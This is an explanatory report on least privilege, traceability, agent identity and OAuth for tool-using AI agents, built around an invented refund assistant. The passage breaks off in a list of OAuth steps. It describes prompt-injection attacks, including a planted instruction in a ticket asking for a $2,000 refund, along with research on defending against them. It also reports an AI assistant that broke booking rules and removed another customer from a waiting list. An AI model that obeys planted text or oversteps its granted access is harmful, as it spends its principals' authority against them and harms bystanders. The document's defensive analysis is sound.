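# Least Privilege and Traceability in Connected AI Systems

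## The two principles and what changes when AI components are connected

Least privilege is the rule that each part of a computer system, whether a person's account or a program, should have only the access its job needs. Traceability means keeping records that let someone follow any action back to the person or organisation that authorised it. Both ideas are decades older than today's AI systems, but they have become harder to apply as companies connect language models (programs trained to read and produce text) to mailboxes, databases and payment services and let them act with little supervision.

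In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies released joint guidance on such systems. CISA named privilege escalation (a component ending up with more access than anyone intended) and accountability gaps among the new risks. According to the trade publication TechInformed, privilege and accountability are also two of the guidance's five risk areas.

### Least privilege and its companion rules

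*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. It is one of the paper's eight design principles for computers that many people share. In one example, an airline's reservations clerks can make bookings, and can cancel them for passengers whose names they can supply. Boarding staff can also print the passenger list for their own flights. The airline may want to prevent reservations clerks from printing the list, so that police requests for it go to a manager.

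Their main reason for the rule was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also pointed out that it shortens investigations, because when someone suspects misuse of a privilege, investigators have to audit only the programs that hold it.

Least privilege specifies only how much access a component should have. To enforce that limit in a running system, a designer needs two more principles from the same list.

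Complete mediation means checking every access to every object for authority. The system needs a reliable way to identify where each request came from, and its designers should distrust any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check. If a manager withdraws a clerk's permission at noon but the system still relies on an approval from nine o'clock, the clerk keeps access.

The other is fail-safe defaults, or denying by default, which means the system refuses everything except what someone has explicitly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder defended this by comparing the effects of design mistakes. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, and somebody soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may never be noticed in normal use.

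They offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one may still be sound, but it deserves further review.

### Why limits need records, and records need limits

The 1975 paper's glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. If ten clerks share one login, the system has one principal, so it cannot set different limits for each clerk or record which of them took an action.

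Access limits are not enough without records, because many wrong actions fall within any sensible limit. A clerk who may refund $100 can refund the wrong customer $100. No access rule will catch that, but a record of who approved the payment and why lets someone find and correct the mistake.

Keeping records without limiting access is worse than limiting access without keeping records. Saltzer and Schroeder considered whether a reliable record of a breach could replace stronger prevention, as when a general who knows that a plan has leaked draws up another. They thought this applied poorly to computers, since a clever attacker can erase the traces. Even a perfect record does not undo the harm, such as money lost in a payment to a thief.

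*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) combines the two requirements for AI systems and adds one of its own. Every consequential action should be traceable to a human, stay within what that human delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. The paper reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented deployments do all of this reliably from end to end. Because it is a narrative review, "few" is an informed judgement rather than a count.

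### Agents, tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

In this report, an agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic pattern as a loop. A person gives a task in ordinary language, such as finding recent emails about an event, summarising them and saving the summary. The model picks a tool (email search), receives the result, uses it to pick the next tool, and continues until the task is done.

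Each step in the loop is a tool call: a structured request, with a tool's name and its arguments, that makes software outside the model do something. Leaving out some bookkeeping fields, a call that looks up an order could look like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "read_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "7731" }
  }
}
```

The model only produces the request. Other software receives it, decides whether to run it, and returns a result, which the model reads as more text.

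The format above is from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. In *What is Model Context Protocol?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compares MCP to USB-C, a single plug that fits many devices. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. By July 2026, developers were downloading its software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools published in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that take actions instead of only reading data.

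Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three roles. The host is the application that the person uses; it holds the conversation, works with the model and handles consent. The host creates a separate client for each outside service, and each client connects only to that service. The server at the other end of the connection offers a set of tools; one server might offer tools for files, for example, and another for a database. The client requests the server's list of tools, the host passes that list to the model, and the model can then call any tool on it.

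Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires servers to implement proper access controls and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, but the protocol cannot enforce that recommendation. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* points out that the specification leaves consent, privacy and tool safety to whoever builds the hosts, clients and servers. An organisation that adopts MCP gets a common way to connect components but still has to build the access limits and activity records itself.

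### The refund assistant, an invented case

Later sections return to the following invented example. An online retailer uses a refund assistant to handle customer complaints. The assistant consists of a planning agent, which decides what to do about each complaint, and a lookup sub-agent, which the planning agent calls to fetch information. The assistant has four tools: `read_ticket`, `read_order`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`.

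Both agents share one standing account, meaning its access stays the same regardless of the day's work. The account can read 200,000 orders and issue refunds of up to $5,000.

A support worker gives the assistant ticket 512, which is about order 7731. The right outcome is an $84 refund and one email to the customer.

A component's exposure, or blast radius, is everything it could read or change if it made a mistake or someone misused it. To handle ticket 512, the assistant needs access to one order, but its account can reach 199,999 others. The refund limit is about sixty times the refund due. The next section shows how to limit this access to what the task requires.

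### Who is asking, and on whose authority

A tool call goes through two checks before it takes effect, and people often confuse them. Authentication establishes who is making the request, and authorization decides whether the request is allowed. Software usually handles both with an access token, a digital credential that a service accepts as proof of certain permissions, typically for a limited time.

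Suppose the order database receives a `read_order` request for order 1204 with the refund assistant's token attached. Authentication succeeds because the request comes from the assistant. Authorization against the standing account also succeeds because 1204 is one of the 200,000 orders that the account can read. But handling ticket 512 doesn't require order 1204, and neither check uses the ticket. Surapani and colleagues make the general point that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack delegated authority for a particular request.

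The current version of MCP allows a stricter check. Each request now carries its own credentials, so a server has no earlier session to rely on. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a shopping basket with an identifying code. Knowing the code should not give anyone access to the basket, and the server should check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it, which is the fifty-year-old principle of complete mediation.

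The model's choice to make a call does not replace any of this. Surapani and colleagues advise treating the model's output as an input to the authorization decision, because they assume that language models cannot reliably judge what they are allowed to do.

Deciding whose authority is being used requires knowing everyone it has passed through. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals in five layers, shown below for the refund case.

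| Principal | Part in the chain | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| User | Starts the task; the source of authority for it | The support worker who hands over ticket 512 |
| Deploying organisation | Chooses the tools, sets policy, supplies credentials | The retailer |
| Planning agent | Interprets the task and picks the steps | The refund assistant's planner |
| Sub-agent | Carries out part of the task | The lookup sub-agent |
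| Tool | Performs the operation | The services behind the four tools |

Authority should narrow, or at least never widen, as it passes down the layers. The top two layers can also conflict. A user may ask for something the organisation's policy forbids, and an organisation may run tools a given user has no right to use. In larger systems the chain branches and merges, so the layers give an order of authority rather than a fixed route.

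The table leaves out the customer because, although she wrote the ticket, she did not delegate anything to the assistant, and only the retailer can decide to pay her. Her words reach the agents as a result from `read_ticket`. Surapani and colleagues distinguish who passed authority to whom from where each piece of text came from, and they note that tools are involved in both. An agent needs permission to use a tool, and the tool can also bring in text written by strangers.

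### The confused deputy and prompt injection

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Hardy's team had also set the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, and gave it permission to write files in its home directory to save the statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

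One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write debugging output. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission, which did allow it, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

It is hard to say which part was broken. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became dangerous only when the team added the extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name would not have helped much, because the same directory held other sensitive files and more would be added. Hardy concluded that the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own special permission, and could not mark which one a given write relied on. Such a program is called a confused deputy. Someone who lacks the program's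 authority induces it to use that authority for them.

The team first fixed the problem with a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some of their other programs soon needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and grant the right to use it. A customer who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. A customer without access to the billing file has no capability for it, and so cannot direct the output there.

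Prompt injection, a newer problem, occurs when an agent wrongly follows text in a document, message or tool result as an instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that agents can't simply ignore every instruction they come across, because following new instructions is part of what makes them useful. An agent summarising one software issue may read that the issue depends on another, and sensibly summarise both. It also has to read a tool's documentation to learn how to use the tool. They distinguish such cases from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Web browsers handle a similar problem with scripts from other sites because they know the address each script came from and can confine it. Agents have no equally dependable way to identify where text came from or limit its effects.

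Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy, in which a system acts on outside text with the user's authority. In the refund case, suppose the message in ticket 512 ends with a sentence telling the reader to refund order 4410 as well, for $2,000. The customer cannot call `issue_refund`, but the assistant can, and the model receives both the support worker's request and the customer's message as text. If the model acts on that sentence, the payment service receives a valid token, an order the account can access and an amount under the limit, so it pays the refund.

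The comparison is imperfect in one respect that matters for defence. Hardy's compiler always wrote where the customer told it to, so one change to the system could remove the fault for every input. A language model may ignore an injected sentence ninety-nine times and follow it on the hundredth, and Christodorescu and colleagues argue that attackers can search for the inputs that get through. Training a model to resist injection makes a bad call less likely but doesn't limit the damage that call can do. That limit depends on the agent's credentials. An agent that reads strangers' text and has no credentials can be led into writing nonsense, but if it also holds an account that pays refunds, a stranger may be able to use it to take money.

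Narrow credentials would not have prevented every recorded attack. Christodorescu and colleagues analysed eleven real attacks on agent systems and found that at least four violated least privilege, including a theft of data through Microsoft Copilot and a leak of secrets from the coding agent Devin. Most of the eleven involved a failure to control where information could flow, which needs separate defences. The researchers chose the cases to show a variety of weaknesses, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often each kind occurs.

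### Why connection makes both principles harder

A conventional refund program reads the ticket, reads the order, pays and sends an email. These steps are written in its code, so a reviewer can work out which permissions it needs. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same observation about phone apps, whose developers can list permissions in advance because each app does a fixed set of things. An agent has no fixed sequence of actions, so nobody knows the right limits until it is given a task. In their example, a browser agent is told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. It needs permission only to open that issue and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the permissions ought to change, but by now the agent has been reading text that an attacker may have written. Wiping its memory and starting again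 would be safe, but the agent would lose its work so far.

The refund assistant can run into the same difficulty halfway through a ticket. It might read order 7731, find a note that this was a replacement for an earlier order, and try to read the earlier one. A careful employee might do the same, but the attempt may also be the effect of a planted sentence, and the retailer can't settle which with a policy it wrote that morning. MCP servers may also change their lists of tools, and Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent approved to read a calendar can later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. Tracing is also harder. An investigator can read a conventional program to learn why it paid a refund, but the explanation for an agent's refund lies largely in what the agent had read at that moment, which is lost if nobody recorded it.

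Connected AI components also pass authority to one another. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term propagation for one principal granting access to another, which in the systems they described was usually a deliberate act by a person. Agents do it routinely. Surapani and colleagues describe a typical failure in which the planning agent summarises the user's request and gives part of the summary to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software and not the user. The call is properly authenticated but no longer linked to the request that justified it. In the refund case, the planner asks the lookup sub-agent for the details of order 7731. Because the two share the standing account, the sub-agent can also pay out $5,000 when its only job is to read one order, which violates least privilege. The order database receives the account's identity but not the support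 worker's, so traceability is lost as well.

Logs also end up scattered, because each service records only its own part. The Model Context Protocol deliberately keeps servers apart. A server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This applies least privilege well, since the payment service does not need to read a customer's complaint. The separation also means that if each of the assistant's four tools sits on its own server, the ticket system logs a read, the order database logs another, the payment service logs $84 going out and the mail service logs a message, but nothing in the four logs links these entries to one job. The whole job is visible only at the host. The specification recommends that clients log their tool use for audit but does not require it, and TechInformed reports that limited audit logging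 is among the weaknesses listed in the NSA's information sheet. Even where all these logs exist, they typically name the account that acted, not the person who authorised the action.

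## Deciding what access each component needs

The refund assistant's account can read 200,000 orders because the retailer set it up before knowing which tickets would arrive. To narrow access, the organisation lists its components and the access each has now, names an owner and a purpose for each, writes down what the task requires, removes any other access, and sets an expiry date on what remains. Most of this is ordinary administration, but writing down what the task requires is hard with agents because the task changes from one request to the next.

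In May 2026, cyber agencies from the US, UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand jointly advised against giving agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, according to CISA's notice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), whose cyber security centre co-wrote the guidance, adds that organisations should deploy agents in increments, keep them to low-risk tasks and enforce strict privilege controls. One reason for caution is that agents inherit the weaknesses of language models, according to the full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An attacker could plant instructions in a phishing email and lead an agent that monitors a mailbox to download malware. The guidance also covers risks from integrations and downstream use, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026),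 so an organisation's list should include services that an agent reaches only indirectly.

### From a list to a grant

The list should name every agent, sub-agent, tool and account, with what each can read or change today. The refund assistant's list has two agents, four tools and one shared account. Reading the source code is a good start, but it can miss things. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) describes software that scans an agent's code for tools, then runs the agent in a controlled setting with a prompt aimed at each tool, to confirm that the tool exists and see what it does. On 500 test agents, with tools drawn from a pool of twenty, the software found 99.7% of the tools and reported none that didn't exist. When the researchers deleted five of the twenty tools from the scan's results, to imitate tools that an outside server supplies, coverage fell to 75%. Having a language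 model guess what might be missing raised it only to about 80%, while a checklist of names to look for raised it to about 94%. The checklist held all twenty names, and most teams couldn't make one that complete, but the result is still a reason to ask the people who run a system what tools it uses before trusting a scan.

Each component then needs a named owner who can answer for it and agree to cut its access, and a purpose narrow enough to rule out some kinds of access. "Handles customer complaints" would justify almost anything, so a much better purpose for the lookup sub-agent is "looks up the order that a ticket is about", which plainly doesn't justify paying refunds.

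To find out what the task requires, the owner can sample finished tasks and note which tools, records and values each one needed. Past logs help, but an agent with wide access may have read more than it needed. Ticket 512 required reading one ticket and one order, paying $84 and sending one email.

The owner can remove the rest more safely by starting with no permissions and adding those the notes show are needed, because trimming the old account leaves in place every permission that nobody thought to question. The resulting permission for a component to take certain actions on certain resources is called a grant, and the actions and resources it covers are its scope.

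A grant also needs an end date. *CreepScope* (2026), a study of the access that agents keep after using it, distinguishes permission at one moment from least privilege over a grant's whole life. An agent can need permission to make a payment at ten o'clock and no longer need it at eleven. For ticket 512, the grant could end when the ticket closes, or after an hour if nobody closes it. Some permissions have to last longer, such as the planner's right to receive new tickets, and these need a review date and an owner who will notice when it passes. The credentials that carry a grant also need to be short-lived, as the next section discusses.

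### How far real grants exceed need

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) examines connectors, the ready-made links through which ChatGPT and Claude reach services such as Gmail. It compares the operations each connector's permissions allowed with those its advertised features needed, and finds that six connectors allowed more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector could use 50 operations but needed 32, and its Google Calendar connector could use 12 but needed 5. For both services, the extra permissions allowed changes and deletions, although the interface advertised only reading. Claude's Gmail and Calendar connectors allowed exactly the operations they needed. These results date from late 2025, and either company may have changed its settings since.

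Skills, the packages of instructions and code that people add to agents, have the same problem on a larger scale. *SkillScope* (2026) reports that 6,590 of 68,312 skills, nearly one in ten, are over-privileged, meaning they take actions beyond the user's current task. This count is an estimate, because the detector scored 94.53% on a combined measure of missed and false detections.

In the best-known measurement for MCP, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) scanned the code of 2,562 MCP servers for operations that touch sensitive resources. They found network operations in 1,438 servers (56%), system operations such as starting other programs in 1,237 (48%), file operations in 613 and low-level memory operations in 25. These figures show how much access the servers' code uses but can't show how much of it is excess, since a server that fetches web pages,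 for example, has to use the network. The more worrying finding is that MCP servers usually run directly on a person's computer, with few barriers like the ones phones use to check apps' permissions and keep apps apart, so a server can do whatever its code is written to do. One blog-publishing server could run system commands and copy files without restriction.

### Five levels at which to cut access

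An organisation can limit access at five levels: the tool list, the invocation (whether a given step may use the tool), the arguments, the data and the delegation. A limit at each level blocks access that limits at the other levels would allow, as the refund case shows.

The planner's tool list keeps `read_ticket`, `issue_refund` and `send_email`, while the lookup sub-agent's list keeps only `read_order`, so the sub-agent can no longer issue refunds. Removing tools is the easiest restriction to make, but it doesn't control how an agent uses the tools it keeps. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of popular agent frameworks, found that by default the frameworks limit which tools an agent has but don't authorize each call. A planner with `issue_refund` could still refund any order.

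Access can also be limited by invocation. The planner doesn't need `issue_refund` while it is reading the customer's message, which is when a planted instruction would reach it. The tool can stay unavailable until the order details have come back and a refund is due, then be removed again after one payment. The one-payment limit matters because the account caps each refund at $5,000 but doesn't cap the number of refunds.

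The grant limits the refund call's arguments to order 7731 and a maximum of $84, which reduces the orders it covers from 200,000 to one. This works only if both values come from somewhere the customer can't write to. The order number can come from a field in the ticket system, provided the retailer checks that the order belongs to the customer's account. The cap can come from the price in the order database. If software copied the amount from the customer's message instead, the customer would be setting the limit.

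In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a case that this kind of limit might have contained. ABC News had reported that an AI assistant, asked to reserve gym classes, changed a booking system to reserve them earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse the removal. If the assistant had been able to change only its own user's bookings, it could not have removed the other customer.

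Order 7731 probably includes an address, a phone number and payment details, but a refund decision requires only the item, the price paid and the delivery status. The order service should drop the other fields before it replies, because once the model has read them, they might end up in an email. The model also sends data out in the arguments of its tool calls. *ToolMinimize* (2026) describes software that intercepts those calls and removes personal details the receiving tool doesn't need.

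**The delegation.** When the planner asks the sub-agent for help, the sub-agent receives the right to read three fields of order 7731, not a copy of the planner's grant. Written out, the whole grant might look like this:

```json
{
  "task": "ticket-512",
  "expires": "when the ticket closes, or after 60 minutes",
  "planner": {
    "read_ticket": { "ticket_id": "512" },
    "issue_refund": { "order_id": "7731", "max_usd": 84, "max_calls": 1 },
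    "send_email": { "to": "customer_of_order_7731", "max_calls": 1 }
  },
  "lookup_sub_agent": {
    "read_order": {
      "order_id": "7731",
      "fields": ["item", "price_paid", "delivery_status"]
    }
  }
}
```

To hold the agents to these values, the retailer still needs an enforcement point, which is software outside the model that allows or blocks each tool call under a written policy. The table shows the cuts added one at a time.

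| After adding a limit on | Orders within reach | Most the assistant can pay out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the standing account) | 200,000 | $5,000 per refund, any number, by either agent |
| Tool list | 200,000 | $5,000 per refund, any number, by the planner only |
| Invocation | 200,000 | $5,000, once |
| Arguments | 1 | $84, once |
| Data | 1, three fields only | $84, once |
| Delegation | 1, three fields, and the sub-agent can never hold more | $84, once |

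The attacker from the previous section, who wanted $2,000 on order 4410, now gets nothing. A customer who lies about order 7731 may still get $84, and the email may still contain something foolish. Recording exposure this way is more informative than a rate of successful attacks. *What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* points out that two agents can fall for the same share of attacks while one writes a bad draft and the other deletes a company's files.

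### Three ways of setting the grant

The most familiar method is to set access by role in advance. An administrator decides what all refund assistants may do. People can read, approve and test the rule, and no model influences it. But a role must allow for the widest case it covers. Because a ticket could concern any order, the role must include access to all 200,000 orders, and its refund limit must cover the largest ordinary refund. Roles therefore work well for removing tools, but they are poorly suited to narrowing the arguments a component can pass to the tools it keeps.

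Granting access per task at run time fixes this when tasks arrive in a regular form. When the support worker hands over ticket 512, ordinary code can fill in the ticket and order numbers, then add the refund cap once it has the price. Open-ended requests need more than ordinary code, and MiniScope is a careful attempt to handle them.

MiniScope works with OAuth, the standard that lets a user connect one application to another without handing over a password. Each service publishes a list of OAuth scopes, and each scope permits certain operations. An agent starts with no permissions and turns the user's request into a plan, which is a list of operations. MiniScope then chooses the set of scopes that covers every operation in the plan and minimises Σ cost(v)·x(v), where cost(v) is the number of operations scope v permits and x(v) is 1 if scope v is chosen and 0 if not. Choosing the narrowest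 scope for each operation separately can give a higher total. Suppose a plan needs operations A and B. One scope permits A and three other operations, another permits B and three others, and a third permits six operations, including both A and B. The two narrower scopes total 4 + 4 = 8, while the shared scope totals 6.

The user can then approve the new scopes once, for the session, or permanently, or refuse them. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks every call against the approved scopes. In one example, a user asks an agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope detects that the plan now needs full access to the mailbox. The user, who asked only for a reply, can refuse.

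Zhu and colleagues tested the method on invented requests covering ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. It added 1–6% to running time, not counting the time users take to decide. They also gave language models the same plans and lists of scopes and asked for the smallest sufficient set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found it 70–83% of the time, and two open models found it 20–34% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but there seems to be little reason to use one for this, since ordinary code calculates the exact answer with very little compute.

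MiniScope can only be as precise as the scopes a service publishes. On ticket 512, it would not help a shop that has a single scope for refunds. It also does not prevent an attack that makes the agent send a different email using a permission the user has already approved.

The remaining method infers the grant from the user's words, and it can restrict a call's arguments. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) notes that an OAuth scope can permit transfers but can't limit them to "transfer $100 to Bob". Its system, PAuth, derives permission for the specific operation from the request and applies a fixed rule to each call. It let through every legitimate task and blocked every hostile call, both on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks for testing agents, and in a separate deployment. Perfect scores usually mean that the test was easier than real use, and real requests are often vaguer, such as "Sort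 out this complaint", which gives no order number or amount.

Inference is also only as safe as the text it starts from. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this in CapScope, a system for coding agents, by requiring the prediction of what a task will need to come before the agent has seen any files or tool output. The host turns that prediction into a limit on authority for the whole task, and a sub-agent can request its own authority only within that limit.

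### Deciding again at every step

Some systems automate access decisions at the invocation level by reassessing which tools the agent should have each time it acts, rather than once per task.

AgenTRIM classifies tools that only read as low risk and tools that change something as high risk. If the agent proposes only reading, it keeps all its reading tools. If it proposes only risky actions, it gets just the tools for those actions. If it proposes both, it gets the reading tools, and the risky actions wait for a later step. A separate language model then approves or rejects each risky call based on a short summary of progress, without seeing the agent's reasoning.

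Betser and colleagues ran 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and 629 versions with planted instructions, using the 2024 model GPT-4o as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 24.3% to 2.3%. The agent also completed 77.1% of its ordinary tasks, up from 71.1%, apparently because the progress summaries stopped it from repeatedly calling the same tool. The delay was about 1.85 times as long, and the cost was about twice as high.

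In the tasks built around Slack, a workplace chat service, 12.7% of attacks still succeeded, mostly through one planted instruction to visit a particular website. AgenTRIM left the tool available because visiting a website counts as reading. The default labels would also fail the retailer. `read_order` would count as low risk because it changes nothing, even though the records of 200,000 customers are the most sensitive data the assistant can reach. Owners can and should relabel tools, but labelling every tool as high risk made the agent fail many more ordinary tasks in the researchers' tests.

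Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, go further and hide a risky tool until the next step both needs it and has authority for it. The tool becomes visible only when the facts established so far include everything it needs to run and everything that authorises its use. An email tool might require the fact "recipient confirmed". Only a trusted step, such as a check with the user, can establish that fact, so text in an incoming message can't unlock the tool.

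The test used 100 simulated tools, 182 tasks and a scripted agent that obeyed every planted instruction whenever it could see the tool involved, so the results don't depend on a model's good judgement. When all the tools were visible, the agent could see 26 risky ones at each step and every attack succeeded. Showing only the tools needed for the next step cut the number of visible risky tools to 0.20 per step, but a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Adding the authorisation rule reduced the number to 0.18 and stopped every attack, and the agent still finished all its tasks. With seven commercially hosted models, including Claude Opus 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro, adding the rule also cut the attack success rate from 25% to zero.

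The system's results depended heavily on how much weight it gave to risk. It scores each route to the goal by adding the number of steps to a risk penalty, which is the weight multiplied by 4 for each high-risk tool, and picks the route with the lowest score. For example, it might have to choose between a one-step route through a high-risk tool and a four-step route that avoids it. With a weight of 2, the short route scores 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 and the safe route scores 4, so the system picks the safe one. With a weight of 0.5, the short route scores 3, so the system picks it but then stops because the tool has no authorisation. At that weight, the system failed half of the tasks that needed authorisation.

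Iyer and Babu acknowledge that the defence fails if planted text can forge the authorising fact. Hiding tools also doesn't prevent bad arguments to a tool the agent may properly use, so once `issue_refund` appears for ticket 512, only the argument limits can stop the planner from misusing it on order 4410.

### The objection that nobody can foresee what an agent will need

Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trade-off between giving an agent more access so that it performs better and restricting its access to follow least privilege. The access their GitLab agent needed became clear only once it had a task. Developers interviewed for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) faced this trade-off too, and reducing risk often meant limiting the autonomy, tool use and open-ended goals that made their product an agent.

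The objection holds for some agents. Nobody can say in advance which files a coding agent will have to open when a user asks it to find out why a program is slow. The objection is much weaker for the refund assistant, because the kinds of action it takes are known before any ticket arrives, and the particular order is known once the ticket arrives. A lot of commercial work is more like refunds than open-ended research, and the unpredictability of one kind of agent doesn't justify giving both kinds the same wide account.

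Even when an agent's needs are unpredictable, it can request access as it goes, and this rarely seems to leave it with more access than necessary. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, analyzed 23,448 multi-step workflows built from Google's published permission tables. In 98.8–99.5% of them, requesting the smallest permission at each step led to the smallest permission for the whole workflow.

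The same study found that some tasks have no single smallest grant, even when their needs are known in advance. To read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use a permission that covers 286 operations across 10 services, some of which change data, or a read-only one that covers 565 operations across 27 services. Neither contains the other. The read-only grant is better for an organisation that fears tampering, while the narrower one is probably better for one that fears leaks. Xu found no single smallest grant for 3.2% of tasks built from Google's tables and roughly 30% of those built from the tables for Microsoft Graph, the gateway to Microsoft's workplace data. The tasks came from the structure of the tables and not from real agents, so the rate in daily use could be quite different. Six leading models chose a minimal grant, one with no needless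 access, in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, but in 22.1% of decisions another option was at least as good on all four of the study's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

Approval requests also take up the user's attention. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope needed the user's approval for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Someone who sees that many prompts may start approving them unread, or choose "always allow" so often that the system regains standing access. Software should therefore decide the requests that a simple rule can settle, so that few reach a person.

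The replacement order from the previous section is such a case. The order service can check whether both orders belong to the same customer, so the retailer doesn't need to know why the assistant asked to read the earlier one. If they do, the service adds read-only access to the same three fields of the earlier order to the grant, and the refund stays fixed at $84 on order 7731. If they don't, the request goes to the support worker who handed over the ticket.

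## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

The grant for ticket 512 lists what each agent may do, but the payment service doesn't read that list. It decides whether to allow a request based on the attached credential. The credential therefore has to contain the retailer's limits. It also has to name the right people, because otherwise the later record won't name them either.

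### What the agent logs in as

An agent can use its user's account, a service account that several programs share, or an identity of its own that acts on the user's behalf.

The quickest option is for the user to hand over a password or run the agent under their own login. This has already become common, according to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from NIST, the US standards institute. The advantage is that the agent can't reach anything the user can't, but it gets all of the user's access. If the support worker who hands over ticket 512 can also edit customers' addresses, so can the assistant, although no refund requires it.

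The effect on the record is worse. Suppose the sentence planted in ticket 512 works and $2,000 goes to order 4410. The payment log will look the same as if the support worker had made the payment. The worker can't prove they didn't make it, and a dishonest worker could blame the assistant for a payment they did make. NIST singles out payments and health records as areas where organisations need non-repudiation, meaning that a person can't credibly deny an action the record attributes to them. A shop whose customers give their passwords to shopping agents may also struggle to tell an agent from a human. Standards bodies are at an early stage of working out how to tie an agent's login to its user's.

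A service account, such as the refund assistant's standing account, belongs to a program instead of a person. Besides having broad permissions, it can give users access they don't have. A trainee who isn't allowed to issue refunds could get one paid by asking the assistant, and the log would name only the account. Microsoft adds in its advice on agent identity that sharing a secret among agents makes revocation slow and incomplete. With a shared secret, the retailer could not cut off the sub-agent without also stopping the planner.

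When the planner has its own identity, the payment log records both the planner and the named support worker it is acting for. NIST recommends giving each agent a unique identifier, credentials and permissions tied to the user or system that operates it. The retailer can then limit each call to what everyone in the chain is allowed to do. If the worker may refund up to $500, the planner up to $5,000, and the grant for this ticket allows up to $84, the limit is the smallest of the three, $84. The worker's limit alone would stop a $600 refund, which the shared account would have let through.

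| The agent logs in as | What it can reach | What the record shows | Effect of cutting it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Everything the user can | The user, even for actions they knew nothing about | The user has to change their own login |
| A shared service account | Whatever any program or user behind it needs | The account only | Every program that shares it stops |
| Its own identity, for a user | At best, only what the user, the agent and the grant all allow | The agent and the user | Only that agent stops |

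A separate identity doesn't by itself narrow an agent's access. Microsoft describes teams that give an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. When the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, they grant a broader role than they intended and move on. Teams also often fail to settle whether an agent acts under its own identity, its user's or a mixture. After an incident, they may then be unable to establish who authorised the action, even with complete logs.

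Some agents, such as one that looks for late parcels overnight, have no user when they act. That agent acts for the retailer, and the record should lead to the employee who owns the agent.

An organisation also has to decide how long an identity should last. Microsoft advises keeping the identity stable and putting the time limit on its permissions, since most real deployments do this and a stable identity can have an owner and regular reviews. The drawback is that somebody has to retire it. According to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, lists the risks that identities can outlive their agents and that an agent's abilities can grow while nobody revisits how far to trust it.

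Finally, the planner has to prove its identity. An API key, a fixed string that a program sends with each request, proves very little, because anyone who copies it can send it too. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) suggest one alternative, SPIFFE, which is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. Software on the machine checks what a program is and where it runs, then issues it an identity, so nobody has to paste a permanent password into a file. In its comments on the paper, the identity company SpruceID (2026) similarly proposed tying an agent's identity and permissions to the environment it runs in.

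### How OAuth issues a token

OAuth 2, the standard that MiniScope builds on, gives an agent a credential separate from its user's password. It involves the user, the client (here the refund assistant), the service that the client wants to use, and an authorization server, which issues the tokens. The retailer runs its own authorization server. Connecting the assistant to the payment service takes six steps:

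1. The assistant sends the support worker's browser to the authorization server with a request that names the assistant, the payment service and the scopes it wants.
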